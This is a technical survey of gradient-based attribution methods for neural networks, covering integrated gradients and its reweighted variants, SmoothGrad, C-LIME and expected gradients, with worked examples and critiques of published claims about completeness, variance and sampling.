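For uniformly drawn baselines, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$. In the opening example, this gives 0.60 for $x_1$ and 0.67 for $x_2$. These are half the values from the uncorrected density $2\alpha$, so the ranking flips here too.

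The theorem saves a lot of computation. Averaging over $m$ random baselines takes $m$ separate path integrals, but an evenly spaced sum with weights $G(\alpha)$ takes only $m$ gradients, the same number as ordinary IG. The weighted sum also converges at the faster rate given earlier.

Path-sampled attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the random baselines. In the example this is $2.2 - 0.93 = 1.27$. When the output saturates early along the path, it is already close to its final value at most of the random baselines, so the attributions have a small sum. For instance, if the output along the path is $1 - e^{-10\alpha}$, the attributions sum to about a tenth of the total rise.

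### The claim of one-third variance

Kamalov and colleagues also argue that path-sampled IG is more stable. They model the gradient along the path as a smooth signal plus white noise, meaning noise of equal strength everywhere and independent between positions. The variance of a weighted integral is then proportional to the integral of the squared weight. For IG this is 1, and for uniformly drawn baselines it is

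$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13 .$$

A test of this result added Gaussian noise to the gradients of three simple functions over 1,000 trials. The measured ratios were between 0.334 and 0.339.

The calculation is correct, but it compares attributions of different sizes. The weights $\alpha$ average one half, so for a constant gradient they halve the signal as well. The standard deviation falls only to $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ of its former value, which makes the noise larger relative to the signal. Rescaling the weights to average 1 turns them into $2\alpha$, and the variance becomes

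$$\int_0^1 (2\alpha)^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac43 ,$$

a third higher than IG's. One could also get the original reduction by multiplying every IG attribution by 0.58, which would make no explanation more reliable.

Under white noise, no weighting with an average of 1 gives a lower variance than IG. The mean of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its mean, so the integral of the squared weight is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the weight is constant. The weight $e^\alpha$, rescaled to average 1, raises the variance by 8%.

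Uneven weights can reduce the variance when some parts of the path are noisier than others. For a constant signal, the best weight at each position is inversely proportional to the noise variance there. Whether to favour the input or the baseline then depends on where real networks have noisy gradients.

### Saturated gradients and truncated paths

Measurements on image classifiers suggest that the noisy part of the path is near the input. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the first position where the output has completed 90% of its total rise. They integrated the gradients separately before and after this position, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs, pre-softmax class scores, and 200 steps.

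The attributions from the first part sum to 90% of the rise and those from the second part to 10%, by completeness. The second part still had the larger attributions in the table, which measures size by the sum of absolute values.

| Network | Average position of the 90% split | Size of later part relative to earlier part | Same ratio with a split at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 1.60 |
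| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.80 |

The attributions from the later, saturated part of the path mostly cancel when summed. The gradients there are smaller than those on the steep rise, but they accumulate because the saturated part is long. On Inception-v3, the full IG map was more similar to the map from the saturated part (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the one from the steep part (0.63). The two partial maps had little in common (0.26).

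Miglani and colleagues therefore proposed keeping only the part before the split. This truncated version is ordinary IG applied to the faded image at the split instead of the photograph. On Inception-v3, that image is on average only 28% of the way from the baseline to the photograph. Completeness holds for the faded image, so the attributions add up to 90% of the original rise.

The truncated maps were more stable on all three networks. On Inception-v3, slight noise in the photograph changed them by up to 53% of their size, compared with 57% for full IG and 67% for the saturated part alone. They also did better in a test that plots the network's output as pixels are removed, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked. The area between the two curves, where larger is better, was 0.284 for truncated IG, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for the saturated part.

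That test may somewhat favour the truncated version. It sets the removed pixels to zero, the baseline value, so it measures how the network behaves on partly blank images. Gradients near the baseline come from dim images, which may resemble partly blank images more than a nearly complete photograph does.

If saturated gradients are mostly noise, path-sampled IG shifts weight in the wrong direction, toward those gradients. When the saturated part of the path starts at 0.28, IG places 72% of its weight there, and drawing baselines uniformly raises this to 92%.

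Explaining the class probability $p$ instead of the class score can also suppress saturated gradients without any change to IG, and the attributions still add up to the change in probability. Miglani and colleagues point out that the softmax multiplies the gradient of the class score by $p(1-p)$ and adds terms from the other classes. The factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. This works only if the probability gets close to 1. If it levels off at 0.5, the factor is at its maximum on the saturated part of the path.

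### Weighting by the rise in output

Truncation gives each gradient a weight of either one or zero. Integrated decision gradients, the method of Walker and colleagues, replaces this cut-off with a continuous weight, the rate $h(\alpha)$ at which the output changes along the path:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,h(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

The weight follows from a proposed axiom that a point on the path should contribute to the attribution if and only if the output is changing there. IG violates this axiom because it gives every gradient equal weight.

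Integrated decision gradients scored better than four other methods in all twelve combinations of three networks and four tests that insert or delete pixels. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet101, the insertion score was 0.498 for IG, 0.535 for truncated IG and 0.592 for integrated decision gradients. The deletion scores, for which lower is better, were 0.181, 0.148 and 0.108 in the same order.

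These comparisons change the target and improve the sampling at the same time, because only integrated decision gradients used adaptively placed points. In the earlier test of both methods with even and adaptive points, more than half of the gain in insertion score came from reducing the sampling error of the new target. That error is large with an even grid because the integrand is the product of two quantities that peak on the same short stretch of the path. In one of the paper's examples, 50 adaptive points gave an attribution map as good as the one from 600 evenly spaced points.

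Walker and colleagues claim that the method keeps IG's axioms, including completeness, when the output never decreases along the path. A one-feature example contradicts this. For $F = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the derivative and the weight are both $2\alpha$, so the attribution is

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha\cdot 2\alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac43 ,$$

while the output rises by 1. The attributions always sum to the integral of $h^2$, and completeness requires the integral of $h$. Even a linear function fails unless its total rise happens to be 1 or 0. For $F = x/2$, the method returns 0.25 instead of 0.5.

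The discrepancy can be large where the score rises steeply. In another of the paper's examples, the class score climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. The integral of $h^2$ is then at least $7.2^2/0.2 \approx 259$, whatever the shape of the climb. Linearity fails too, because doubling the network's output would quadruple every attribution.

The error in the proof is in a change of variables. The proof replaces the position $\alpha$ with the output $\beta$. Since $h\,d\alpha = d\beta$, the formula becomes

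$$(x_i - x'_i)\int \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\beta ,$$

which the proof treats as a path integral like IG. But a path integral multiplies each derivative by the rate at which the feature changes with the variable of integration. With $\beta$ as the variable, that rate is $(x_i - x'_i)/h$ rather than $x_i - x'_i$. Using the correct rate cancels the new weight and leaves ordinary IG.

The benchmark results don't depend on the proof, because insertion and deletion scores use only the order in which the attributions rank the pixels. The failure matters to anyone who reads an attribution as the amount a pixel contributes to the model's output.

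### Dividing the output change at each step

*IDGI*, which divides the output change at each step in proportion to squared gradients, restores completeness. If the output changes by $d$ across a step, feature $i$ receives

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,d , \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

*IDGI* splits each step along the path into a component in the direction of the gradient and one perpendicular to it. To first order, only the component along the gradient changes the output. Suppose the gradient is $(3, 1)$ and both features move by 0.1. IG attributes 0.30 to the first feature and 0.10 to the second. Of these amounts, 0.36 and 0.04 come from the component along the gradient, and −0.06 and +0.06 come from the perpendicular component. The perpendicular contributions sum to zero, so *IDGI* treats them as noise and drops them.

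But the perpendicular component also carries information about how far each feature moved and in which direction. For $F = x_1 - x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, IG returns 2 and −1, the values of the function's two terms. The squared derivatives are equal, so IDGI splits the total of 1 evenly and gives $x_2$ a credit of 0.5 even though it lowered the output. A feature that doesn't move can also get credit if the network is sensitive to it, so black pixels can score above zero with a black baseline. Some users may welcome that, but the score then can't be the effect of changing the pixel.

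The same example shows that IDGI lacks linearity. Applied separately to $x_1$ and $-x_2$, it gives attributions of 2 and −1, which don't match the ones it gives for the whole function. *IDGI* acknowledges this and argues that people usually explain complex non-linear networks rather than linear combinations of models. Averaging several networks' predictions is a common exception.

*Strengthening Interpretability* repeated the IDGI experiments on ten networks, using 33,000 to 39,000 photographs for each. With 128 steps, IDGI improved the insertion score in 27 of 30 combinations of network and path. On InceptionV3 with the straight path, the score rose from 0.135 to 0.419. The score fell by less than 0.01 in the other three combinations, which were MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2 on the blurred path. ResNet152V2 also scored slightly worse with IDGI on the straight path in a related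 test. All four networks have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, but the study could not establish whether these were the cause.

IDGI depended much more on the step count than IG did. On InceptionV3, increasing the count from 8 to 128 steps raised the insertion score by 0.024 for IG and by 0.224 for IDGI. On ResNet101V2, IDGI scored 0.195 with 32 steps, 0.223 with 64 and 0.262 with 128, so it was still improving at the largest count tested. IDGI's completeness gap is zero at every step count, so it can't be used to detect this dependence.

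The study explains this sensitivity with a Taylor approximation. IDGI assumes the gradient at the start of a step accounts for the whole change in output across that step, which holds only if the change is small. With few steps, one or two gradients can determine almost the whole attribution. For the InceptionV3 photograph discussed earlier, the class probability rose almost entirely in the first quarter of the path. Eight steps would put only two gradients in that quarter, one of them at the black image. These two would determine about 93% of the attribution under IDGI but would have a quarter of the total weight under IG.

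### Entropy-regularised weights

Myana and colleagues keep IDGI's division of the output change but replace the squared derivatives with a softmax of them:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)} .$$

These weights have the highest entropy, meaning they are as close to equal as possible, among all non-negative weights that sum to 1 and keep the average squared derivative above a given level. A very large temperature $\tau$ gives every feature the same weight, and a very small one gives all the weight to the feature with the largest derivative. They recommend $\tau = 3$, after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000.

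The softmax makes the result depend on the scale of the gradient. For a gradient of $(3, 1)$ and $\tau = 3$, the shares are 94% and 6%, close to IDGI's 90% and 10%. For $(0.3, 0.1)$ they are 51% and 49%, while IDGI's are still 90% and 10%. Rescaling the output or changing the units of the inputs can therefore change which features seem important, unless the user adjusts $\tau$ to match.

A feature that the network ignores also gets a positive share, since $\exp(0) = 1$. With a gradient of $(3, 0)$, the ignored feature receives 5% of the change in output. IG, IDGI and integrated decision gradients all give it zero. When most of the gradients in an image are small, much of the output change is spread nearly evenly over the pixels. This barely affects their order, so it is hard to detect with a ranking test.

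The next table gives each method's exact target for the opening example, $F = 1.2x_1 + x_2^2$, whose output rises by 2.2.

| Method | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Truncated IG (90%) | 1.12 | 0.86 | 1.98 |
| Path-weighted IG, weight $e^\alpha$ | 2.06 | 2.00 | 4.06 |
| Path-sampled IG, uniform baselines | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 2.64 | 2.53 | 5.17 |
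| IDGI | 1.22 | 0.98 | 2.20 |
| Entropy-regularised IG, $\tau = 3$ | 1.07 | 1.13 | 2.20 |

On ResNet101, the insertion score was 0.489 for entropy-regularised IG, 0.492 for IDGI and 0.395 for IG. Myana and colleagues report larger gains in stability, averaging a factor of about 47 over the next-best method. However, two of their three stability measures use the absolute change in the attributions when the image changes slightly, so a method that produces smaller attributions automatically scores better on them.

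On ResNet101, entropy-regularised IG scored about 8,000 times lower than IG on one of the absolute measures. On the third, relative measure, which divides by the size of the attributions, the improvement was 28-fold. Across the six ImageNet networks in the main test, entropy-regularised IG was between 1.4 and 13 times as stable as the next-best method on the relative measure. This is still a clear improvement, but stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because with a very large $\tau$ the map is uniform, and hence almost perfectly stable, for every image.

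A variant that multiplies each weight by the sign of the derivative did better on one test and worse on another. On ResNet101, it increased the overlap between the map and the outline of the object from 0.162 to 0.251, but lowered the insertion score from 0.489 to 0.311, below that of IG. Myana and colleagues suggest that background pixels raise the output at some points on the path and lower it at others, so their signed contributions cancel. Removing those pixels can still change the output, which would explain the worse insertion score.

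### The cases for and against reweighting

The argument for reweighting is strongest when the goal is to rank pixels. On the three networks that Miglani and colleagues tested, saturated gradients made up more than half of IG's total magnitude. They were also less stable than gradients from the steep part and produced worse rankings. Walker and colleagues found that truncation also improved insertion and deletion scores on three other networks. Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so IG can satisfy it even when large positive and negative values obscure the map.

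The opposing argument is that a flat output doesn't imply unimportant features. The output of the earlier function $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + \min(4x_3, 1)$ is flat after the first quarter of the path from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, but each feature still matters equally on its own. Resetting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, resetting $x_2$ raises it to 2, and resetting $x_3$ lowers it to 0. IG's attributions of 1, −1 and 1 match these effects in size and direction.

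Truncated IG gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ only 0.05 and −0.05, because it stops before most of their effect has accumulated. Integrated decision gradients gives them 0.25 and −0.25, and $x_3$ gets 4. IDGI gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ about 0.005 each, with the same sign. The gradients on the flat stretch contain no noise in this example, and discarding them hides two of the three important features. The measurements on real classifiers don't show how much of the saturated part is such opposing effects and how much is noise, since both produce large attributions with a small sum.

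Giving up IG's weights also means giving up at least one of its axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the study of cost sharing in economics, according to which path methods are the only ones that always combine completeness and linearity with two more basic properties. (They add that averages over several paths qualify too.) For weights along a fixed line the reason is simple. With a weight $g(\alpha)$ chosen in advance, the attributions miss the correct total by

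$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - g(\alpha)\big)\,h(\alpha)\,d\alpha ,$$

and this is zero for every possible network only if the weight is 1 everywhere. IDGI and entropy-regularised IG avoid the problem by letting the weights depend on the network's gradients, at the cost of linearity.

Completeness matters most when people use the model's output as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. A customer whose premium rises by \$60 can reasonably expect the listed reasons to add up to \$60. Attributions from methods such as integrated decision gradients don't add up this way, and rescaling them to the right total wouldn't restore the proportions between features. IDGI's attributions do add up to \$60, but they may show a feature that lowered the premium as having raised it.

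For image maps, Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path. If the output saturates while the gradients stay large, they recommend comparing the truncated map with the full one. This needs no extra gradients, since the truncated map uses a subset of those already computed for IG.

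## Averaging gradients over random noise and random baselines

The methods in the last section reweight the path, but they still compute every gradient between the baseline and the input. SmoothGrad needs no baseline, since it averages gradients over $m$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla F(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature.

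### The gradient of a blurred network

Let $F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E[F(x+\varepsilon)]$ be the network's average output over the noise, which is a blurred version of $F$. For a continuous network, including one with ReLU kinks, the gradient of this average equals the average gradient, so $\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E[\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)]$. SmoothGrad is therefore a Monte Carlo estimate of the gradient of $F_\sigma$.

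In the function $F(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, the sine term changes the output by at most 0.1 but makes the derivative swing between −4 and 6. Gaussian blurring with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies a wave $\sin(\omega x)$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this shrinks the sine term by a factor of about 270,000 and leaves a derivative of about 1. A sine term with ten times the wavelength would keep 88% of its amplitude.

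Smoothing removes the network's small, rapid fluctuations, and whether that is an improvement depends on the question. The fluctuations hardly matter for the effect of a visible change to a picture, but they matter a lot to someone studying how invisible changes fool a classifier. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats the smoothed network as a substitute for the original. It measures each network's complexity by the typical frequency of its fluctuations, and the substitute's faithfulness by the gap between the two frequencies.

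The table shows how the noise width $\sigma$ changes the target and how the number of copies changes the error. It uses the earlier saturating function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$. The derivative at each copy is 1 if the noise moves the copy below 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Noise width $\sigma$ | Target | Typical error with 50 copies | Typical error with 800 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
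| 1 | 0.159 | 0.052 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.065 | 0.016 |

Narrow noise gives the smallest absolute error but the largest error relative to the target. With 50 copies, the relative error is 93% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 21% at $\sigma = 2$. About a third of the 50-copy runs at $\sigma = 0.5$ return exactly zero because none of their copies reach the slope.

Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level and the number of copies by eye, because they had no correct map to compare with. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best on the Inception network, although the ideal amount varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies, but each pixel's score may not have converged by then, since 50 copies give 1 ± 0.5 in the ripple example.

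### Signed and absolute gradients

Many maps show only the absolute value of each score. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because the sign depends on the background. For example, a ball has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients when it is bright on a dark one. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

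The order of averaging and taking absolute values matters because positive and negative gradients can cancel when averaged. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), which tests how well someone can copy a network from its explanations, takes the absolute value of SmoothGrad's output, after any cancellation. Luo and colleagues avoid cancellation by taking the absolute value of each gradient before averaging.

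The two orders can rank features differently. Let $F = x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_1) + 2x_2$ with $\sigma = 0.1$. The signed averages are 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 3.25 for $x_1$ and still 2 for $x_2$. The larger score for $x_1$ measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in either direction, while the signed score measures the net trend. Averaging over more noisy copies won't make the two scores converge, because they estimate different quantities.

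Taking the absolute value after averaging also gives unimportant pixels a faint positive score, which shrinks as the number of noisy copies $m$ grows. Suppose a background pixel's derivative varies over the noisy copies like a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The signed average has an expected value of zero, but its absolute value has an expected value of $0.80\,s/\sqrt m$, or $0.11s$ with 50 copies. Taking the absolute value before averaging gives an expected score of $0.80s$ for any $m$.

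### How many copies are enough

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves a bound for the signed version. It assumes that the noisy copies are independent Gaussian draws and that the length of the gradient never exceeds some number $G$. For a network with $n$ features, if

$$m \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{G}{t}\right)^2 \ln\frac{n}{\delta},$$

then the computed attribution lies within distance $t$ of its target with probability at least $1-\delta$. $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the network. Halving the tolerance $t$ takes four times as many copies. The number of features matters much less: with $\delta = 0.05$, going from 13 features to the 150,528 of a colour photograph multiplies the bound by only 2.7.

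The noise width does not appear in the bound, because $G$ is a limit over all inputs. In practice, the gradient usually varies less over a narrow neighbourhood, which helps explain why convergence is faster with less noise. The paper's experiments also needed far fewer copies than the theory required.

The constant $C$ has no stated value, so the bound doesn't give an actual number of copies. Hoeffding's inequality does, for a single feature whose derivative always lies in an interval of width $R$:

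$$m = \frac{R^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

In the saturating example, $R = 1$, so the formula gives 185 copies for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. With $\sigma = 1$, about 50 are enough. The formula gives a higher number because it uses only the range of the derivative, and a derivative that is usually zero varies much less than its range allows.

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) applies the same inequality to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method passes the output score backwards through the network, and each unit divides its share among its inputs according to their contributions. Averages of LRP maps also converge at the rate $1/\sqrt m$, whether the copies of the input differ by added noise or, as in medical imaging, by shifts in colour.

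The range $R$ behaves differently, however. For gradients, the bound on it grows with the network's weights. For the variant LRP-β, it depends only on the number of layers $L$ and on $\beta$, which sets how much negative contributions count. Binder and colleagues obtain $R = 1$ for $\beta = 0$ and

$$R = 2^{L-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{L-1}$$

for larger $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and ten layers this is 786,432, and the formula for $m$ then asks for more than 100 trillion maps to reach an error of 0.1. The case $\beta = 0$ needs only 185, but its scores add up to at most 1 over the whole image. In a colour photograph, an error of 0.1 is at least 15,000 times the average score, so the guarantee says little about single pixels.

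Independence from the weights is also less of an advantage than it seems, because doubling the weights and biases in a network's last layer doubles both a gradient map and its sampling error, so the relative error doesn't change.

### The connection with LIME

LIME, a popular explanation method, works without using gradients. It records the network's output on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to those outputs, and reports the model's weights. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* studies a version called C-LIME, which alters the input with Gaussian noise and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. Unlike the original LIME, C-LIME doesn't weight copies by their distance from the input or penalise complicated models.

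With unlimited samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same attribution. For one feature the proof takes two lines. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $p'(z) = -\frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(z)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\int F'(z)\,p(z)\,dz = -\int F(z)\,p'(z)\,dz = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (z-x)\,F(z)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

The left side is the quantity SmoothGrad estimates. The right side is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, which is the slope of a least-squares line. Han and colleagues derived SmoothGrad by fitting a linear model to the network's gradients. For Gaussian noise, fitting the model to the network's outputs gives the same weights.

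With the same number of noisy copies, C-LIME has a much larger sampling error than SmoothGrad, because one backward pass returns all $n$ derivatives while one forward pass returns a single output. For a linear network, SmoothGrad is exact with one copy, but C-LIME must solve for $n$ weights and a constant, so a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs takes 150,529 copies. The paper's bound for C-LIME, which assumes outputs between −1 and 1, accordingly grows with $n\ln(n/\delta)$, compared with $\ln(n/\delta)$ for SmoothGrad.

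The paper also proves that the shared target changes gradually with the input. It states that if the input moves by a distance $h$, the target moves by at most $Gh/(2\sigma)$, but the constant ½ is slightly too small. For $F = |x|$, $G$ is 1 and the target changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ near zero, which exceeds $0.5/\sigma$. Replacing ½ with $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ corrects the bound, and doubling the noise still halves it. Wider noise therefore gives nearby inputs more similar explanations, but it does so by blurring the network more.

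### AdaptGrad's noise

SmoothGrad adds the same amount of noise to every pixel, which pushes some values outside the valid pixel range. Zhou, Wang and colleagues measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024). With 20% noise, 12.6% of the noisy pixel values were out of range, and every photograph had some. Averaging more noisy copies doesn't help, because the out-of-range values are part of the distribution that SmoothGrad samples from.

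*AdaptGrad* (2025) remedies this by giving each pixel its own noise width. At the recommended setting, the width is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, divided by 2.24. The next table compares the two methods for pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

| Pixel value | SmoothGrad: noise width | SmoothGrad: out of range | AdaptGrad: noise width | AdaptGrad: out of range |
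|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.04 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.2% | 0.22 | 2.5% |

AdaptGrad adds no noise to a fully black or white pixel, so it returns the plain gradient for an image made only of such pixels. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, the average noise width is 0.11, roughly half of SmoothGrad's. AdaptGrad therefore changes the target both by keeping values in range and by adding less noise overall. Comparing it with SmoothGrad at 11% noise would help separate these effects.

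Zhou and colleagues conclude that AdaptGrad removes almost all the noise from gradient maps. Part of their evidence is visual, and two of their four measures describe how concentrated a map is and how much information it contains. But a clean map can still describe the network poorly. The share of out-of-range values doesn't measure error either, since a linear network has the same gradient at those values as anywhere else. Their argument therefore depends on how real networks behave on unnatural inputs.

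### Expected gradients

Expected gradients averages IG over baselines $x'$ drawn at random from the training set $D$:

$$\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The exact attributions add up to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the training set. Black pixels can now get a nonzero score, because most baselines aren't black in the same places.

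With a fixed budget of $N$ gradients, one could draw a few baselines and follow each path closely, or draw many baselines and visit each path once. Suppose there are $k$ independent points on each of $N/k$ paths. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single sample into two parts. $V_b$ is the variance of the exact IG score from one baseline to another, and $V_p$ is the average variance of the samples along one path. Averaging $k$ points on a path divides $V_p$ by $k$ but leaves $V_b$ unchanged. Averaging over the $N/k$ paths then gives

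$$\frac{k}{N}\left(V_b + \frac{V_p}{k}\right) = \frac{k\,V_b + V_p}{N}.$$

Extra points on the same path therefore never help, and $k = 1$ is best whenever the baselines matter at all.

For the saturating function at $x = 2$, with baselines drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the target is 0.25, $V_b$ is 0.104 and $V_p$ is 0.25. The table shows the typical error for several ways of allocating 200 gradients.

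| Baselines | Points per baseline | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 2, one in each half of the path | 0.038 |
| 200 | 1, with positions spread over 200 equal intervals | 0.037 |

In the table, taking one point in each half of the path works better than taking 200 fully independent samples, so the rule fails when the points on a path aren't independent. But spreading the 200 positions evenly over all the samples works slightly better, and it keeps one point per baseline. The rule also doesn't apply when the target is an average over a short, fixed list of baselines. Using the whole list removes the error from choosing baselines, so all the remaining gradients can be used to sample the paths.

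Erion and colleagues tested how many background samples (their term for baselines) the attributions need to converge, using a synthetic data set with 60 features, some of them strongly correlated. They explained all 1,000 examples using 1,000 background samples, repeated this with fewer, and measured the mean absolute difference between the resulting attributions. The attributions had largely converged by 100 to 200 background samples, so the researchers used 200 in their benchmarks.

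That number is a reasonable start for similar data but not a general rule. In the example above, 200 independent samples still leave a typical error of 17%. Erion and colleagues also used 200 samples for their ImageNet maps, where the network and the baselines vary far more than in the synthetic data.

They use one draw per training example for their image models and ten for a model that predicts how leukaemia patients respond to drugs. To avoid loading extra data, they take the baselines from the other examples in the same training batch.

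### Paired and evenly spread noise

Independent draws leave gaps and clusters by chance. Antithetic sampling counters this by using each noise pattern twice, as $\varepsilon$ and as $-\varepsilon$. If the two gradients have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged gradient is $1+\rho$ times what it would be with the same number of independent draws.

Mirrored pairs eliminate the error for $F = x^2$, because the gradient is linear and the errors on the two sides cancel. For the saturating function with $\sigma = 1$, they reduce the typical error by only 10%. For the ripple function at $x = 0$, they raise the typical error by 41%, because the derivative is the same on both sides and the mirrored copy adds no information.

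Quasi-random sampling spreads all the points evenly instead of pairing them. The gain is large in one dimension, where stratified sampling with 50 equally likely intervals cuts the typical error in the saturating example from 0.052 to 0.005. The gain nearly vanishes for noise over a whole photograph. SmoothGrad would therefore benefit only if the gradient varied mainly along a few directions that the points covered well. Expected gradients is better suited to quasi-random sampling because the position on the path is a single number.

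Both techniques also help estimate the slope of a blurred program that has no useful derivative, such as a sorting routine, but the reduction in noise there doesn't carry over to attributions. The estimate for such a program has to use outputs, for example by averaging $F(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. For $F(x) = 10 + x$ at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, a single sample has a standard deviation of about 100, although the true slope is 1. A pair of opposite samples cancels the constant 10 and reduces the standard deviation to 1.4. SmoothGrad doesn't have this problem because it averages gradients, and the gradient of this function is 1 everywhere.

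In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) replace SmoothGrad's sampling of whole gradients with a method called SmoothDiff. It breaks the average gradient down into average derivatives for parts of the network and smooths only the non-linear functions that make gradients erratic. They report a speedup of more than 100 times.

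Calculating the average gradient layer by layer can give a different result from SmoothGrad, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated. For example, with two ReLUs in a row and an input of zero, both derivatives are 1 for half of the noisy copies and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 0.5, but multiplying the two average derivatives gives 0.25. How close a layer-by-layer method comes to SmoothGrad therefore depends on how it handles these correlations.

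### Choosing representative baselines

Another option for expected gradients is to choose a small set of baselines that represents the whole data set. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, do this with a fast form of kernel thinning, which looks for a subset on which the averages of many smooth functions are close to their averages over the full data. The algorithm keeps about $\sqrt n$ of $n$ examples. Reducing 20,000 examples to 128 took less than a second.

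They tested this with expected gradients on 18 data sets, using attributions computed with a much larger set of baselines as the reference. The compressed set's error was lower than that of random subsets of the same size, by 35% on the digit set MNIST, 40% on the clothing set Fashion-MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10. Its attributions also varied less between repetitions. Overall, random sampling needed two to three times as many baselines to match the compressed set. If errors shrink as $1/\sqrt m$, the three reductions imply that random sampling would need 2.4, 2.8 and 1.6 times as many baselines, so the advantage on CIFAR-10 looks smaller than the overall range.

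Baniecki and colleagues prove that a good subset limits the error in a network's average output when some features take values from the data. Expected gradients averages gradients, which can change abruptly even where the output is smooth. The proof therefore supports using the method here less strongly than the measured reductions do.

Clustering the data and using the cluster centres did not consistently improve on random sampling. One likely reason is that weighting the centres equally does not reflect cluster sizes. If 90 examples form one cluster and 10 form another, each cluster gets half the weight, which changes the average being estimated.

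Compression reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the baselines. In the example with 200 single-point samples, a perfectly representative set of baselines would lower the typical error from 0.042 to 0.035, because the random positions on the paths would still contribute $V_p$. Compression also weakens the case for using one point per path, because once $V_b$ is close to zero, more points on the same paths reduce the error almost as well as new baselines. Someone with 128 well-chosen baselines can therefore compute any further gradients on the existing paths.

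### Random seeds

A program that samples at random starts from a number called a seed, and a different seed gives different samples. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) shows three LIME maps for one photograph of a matchstick, made with the same classifier and settings but different seeds. The maps highlight different regions. This sensitivity is easy to miss in benchmarks because a method's average accuracy over a data set can stay the same while individual maps change.

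For SmoothGrad, Bansal and colleagues varied the number of copies instead of the seed. On 1,735 ImageNet photographs, they compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100 to 800. The maps were less consistent for ordinary classifiers than for robust ones, which are trained to ignore tiny changes to the image. In one example the maps looked stable, but the pixel-by-pixel difference between the 50-copy and 800-copy maps was more than five times larger for the ordinary classifier than for the robust one.

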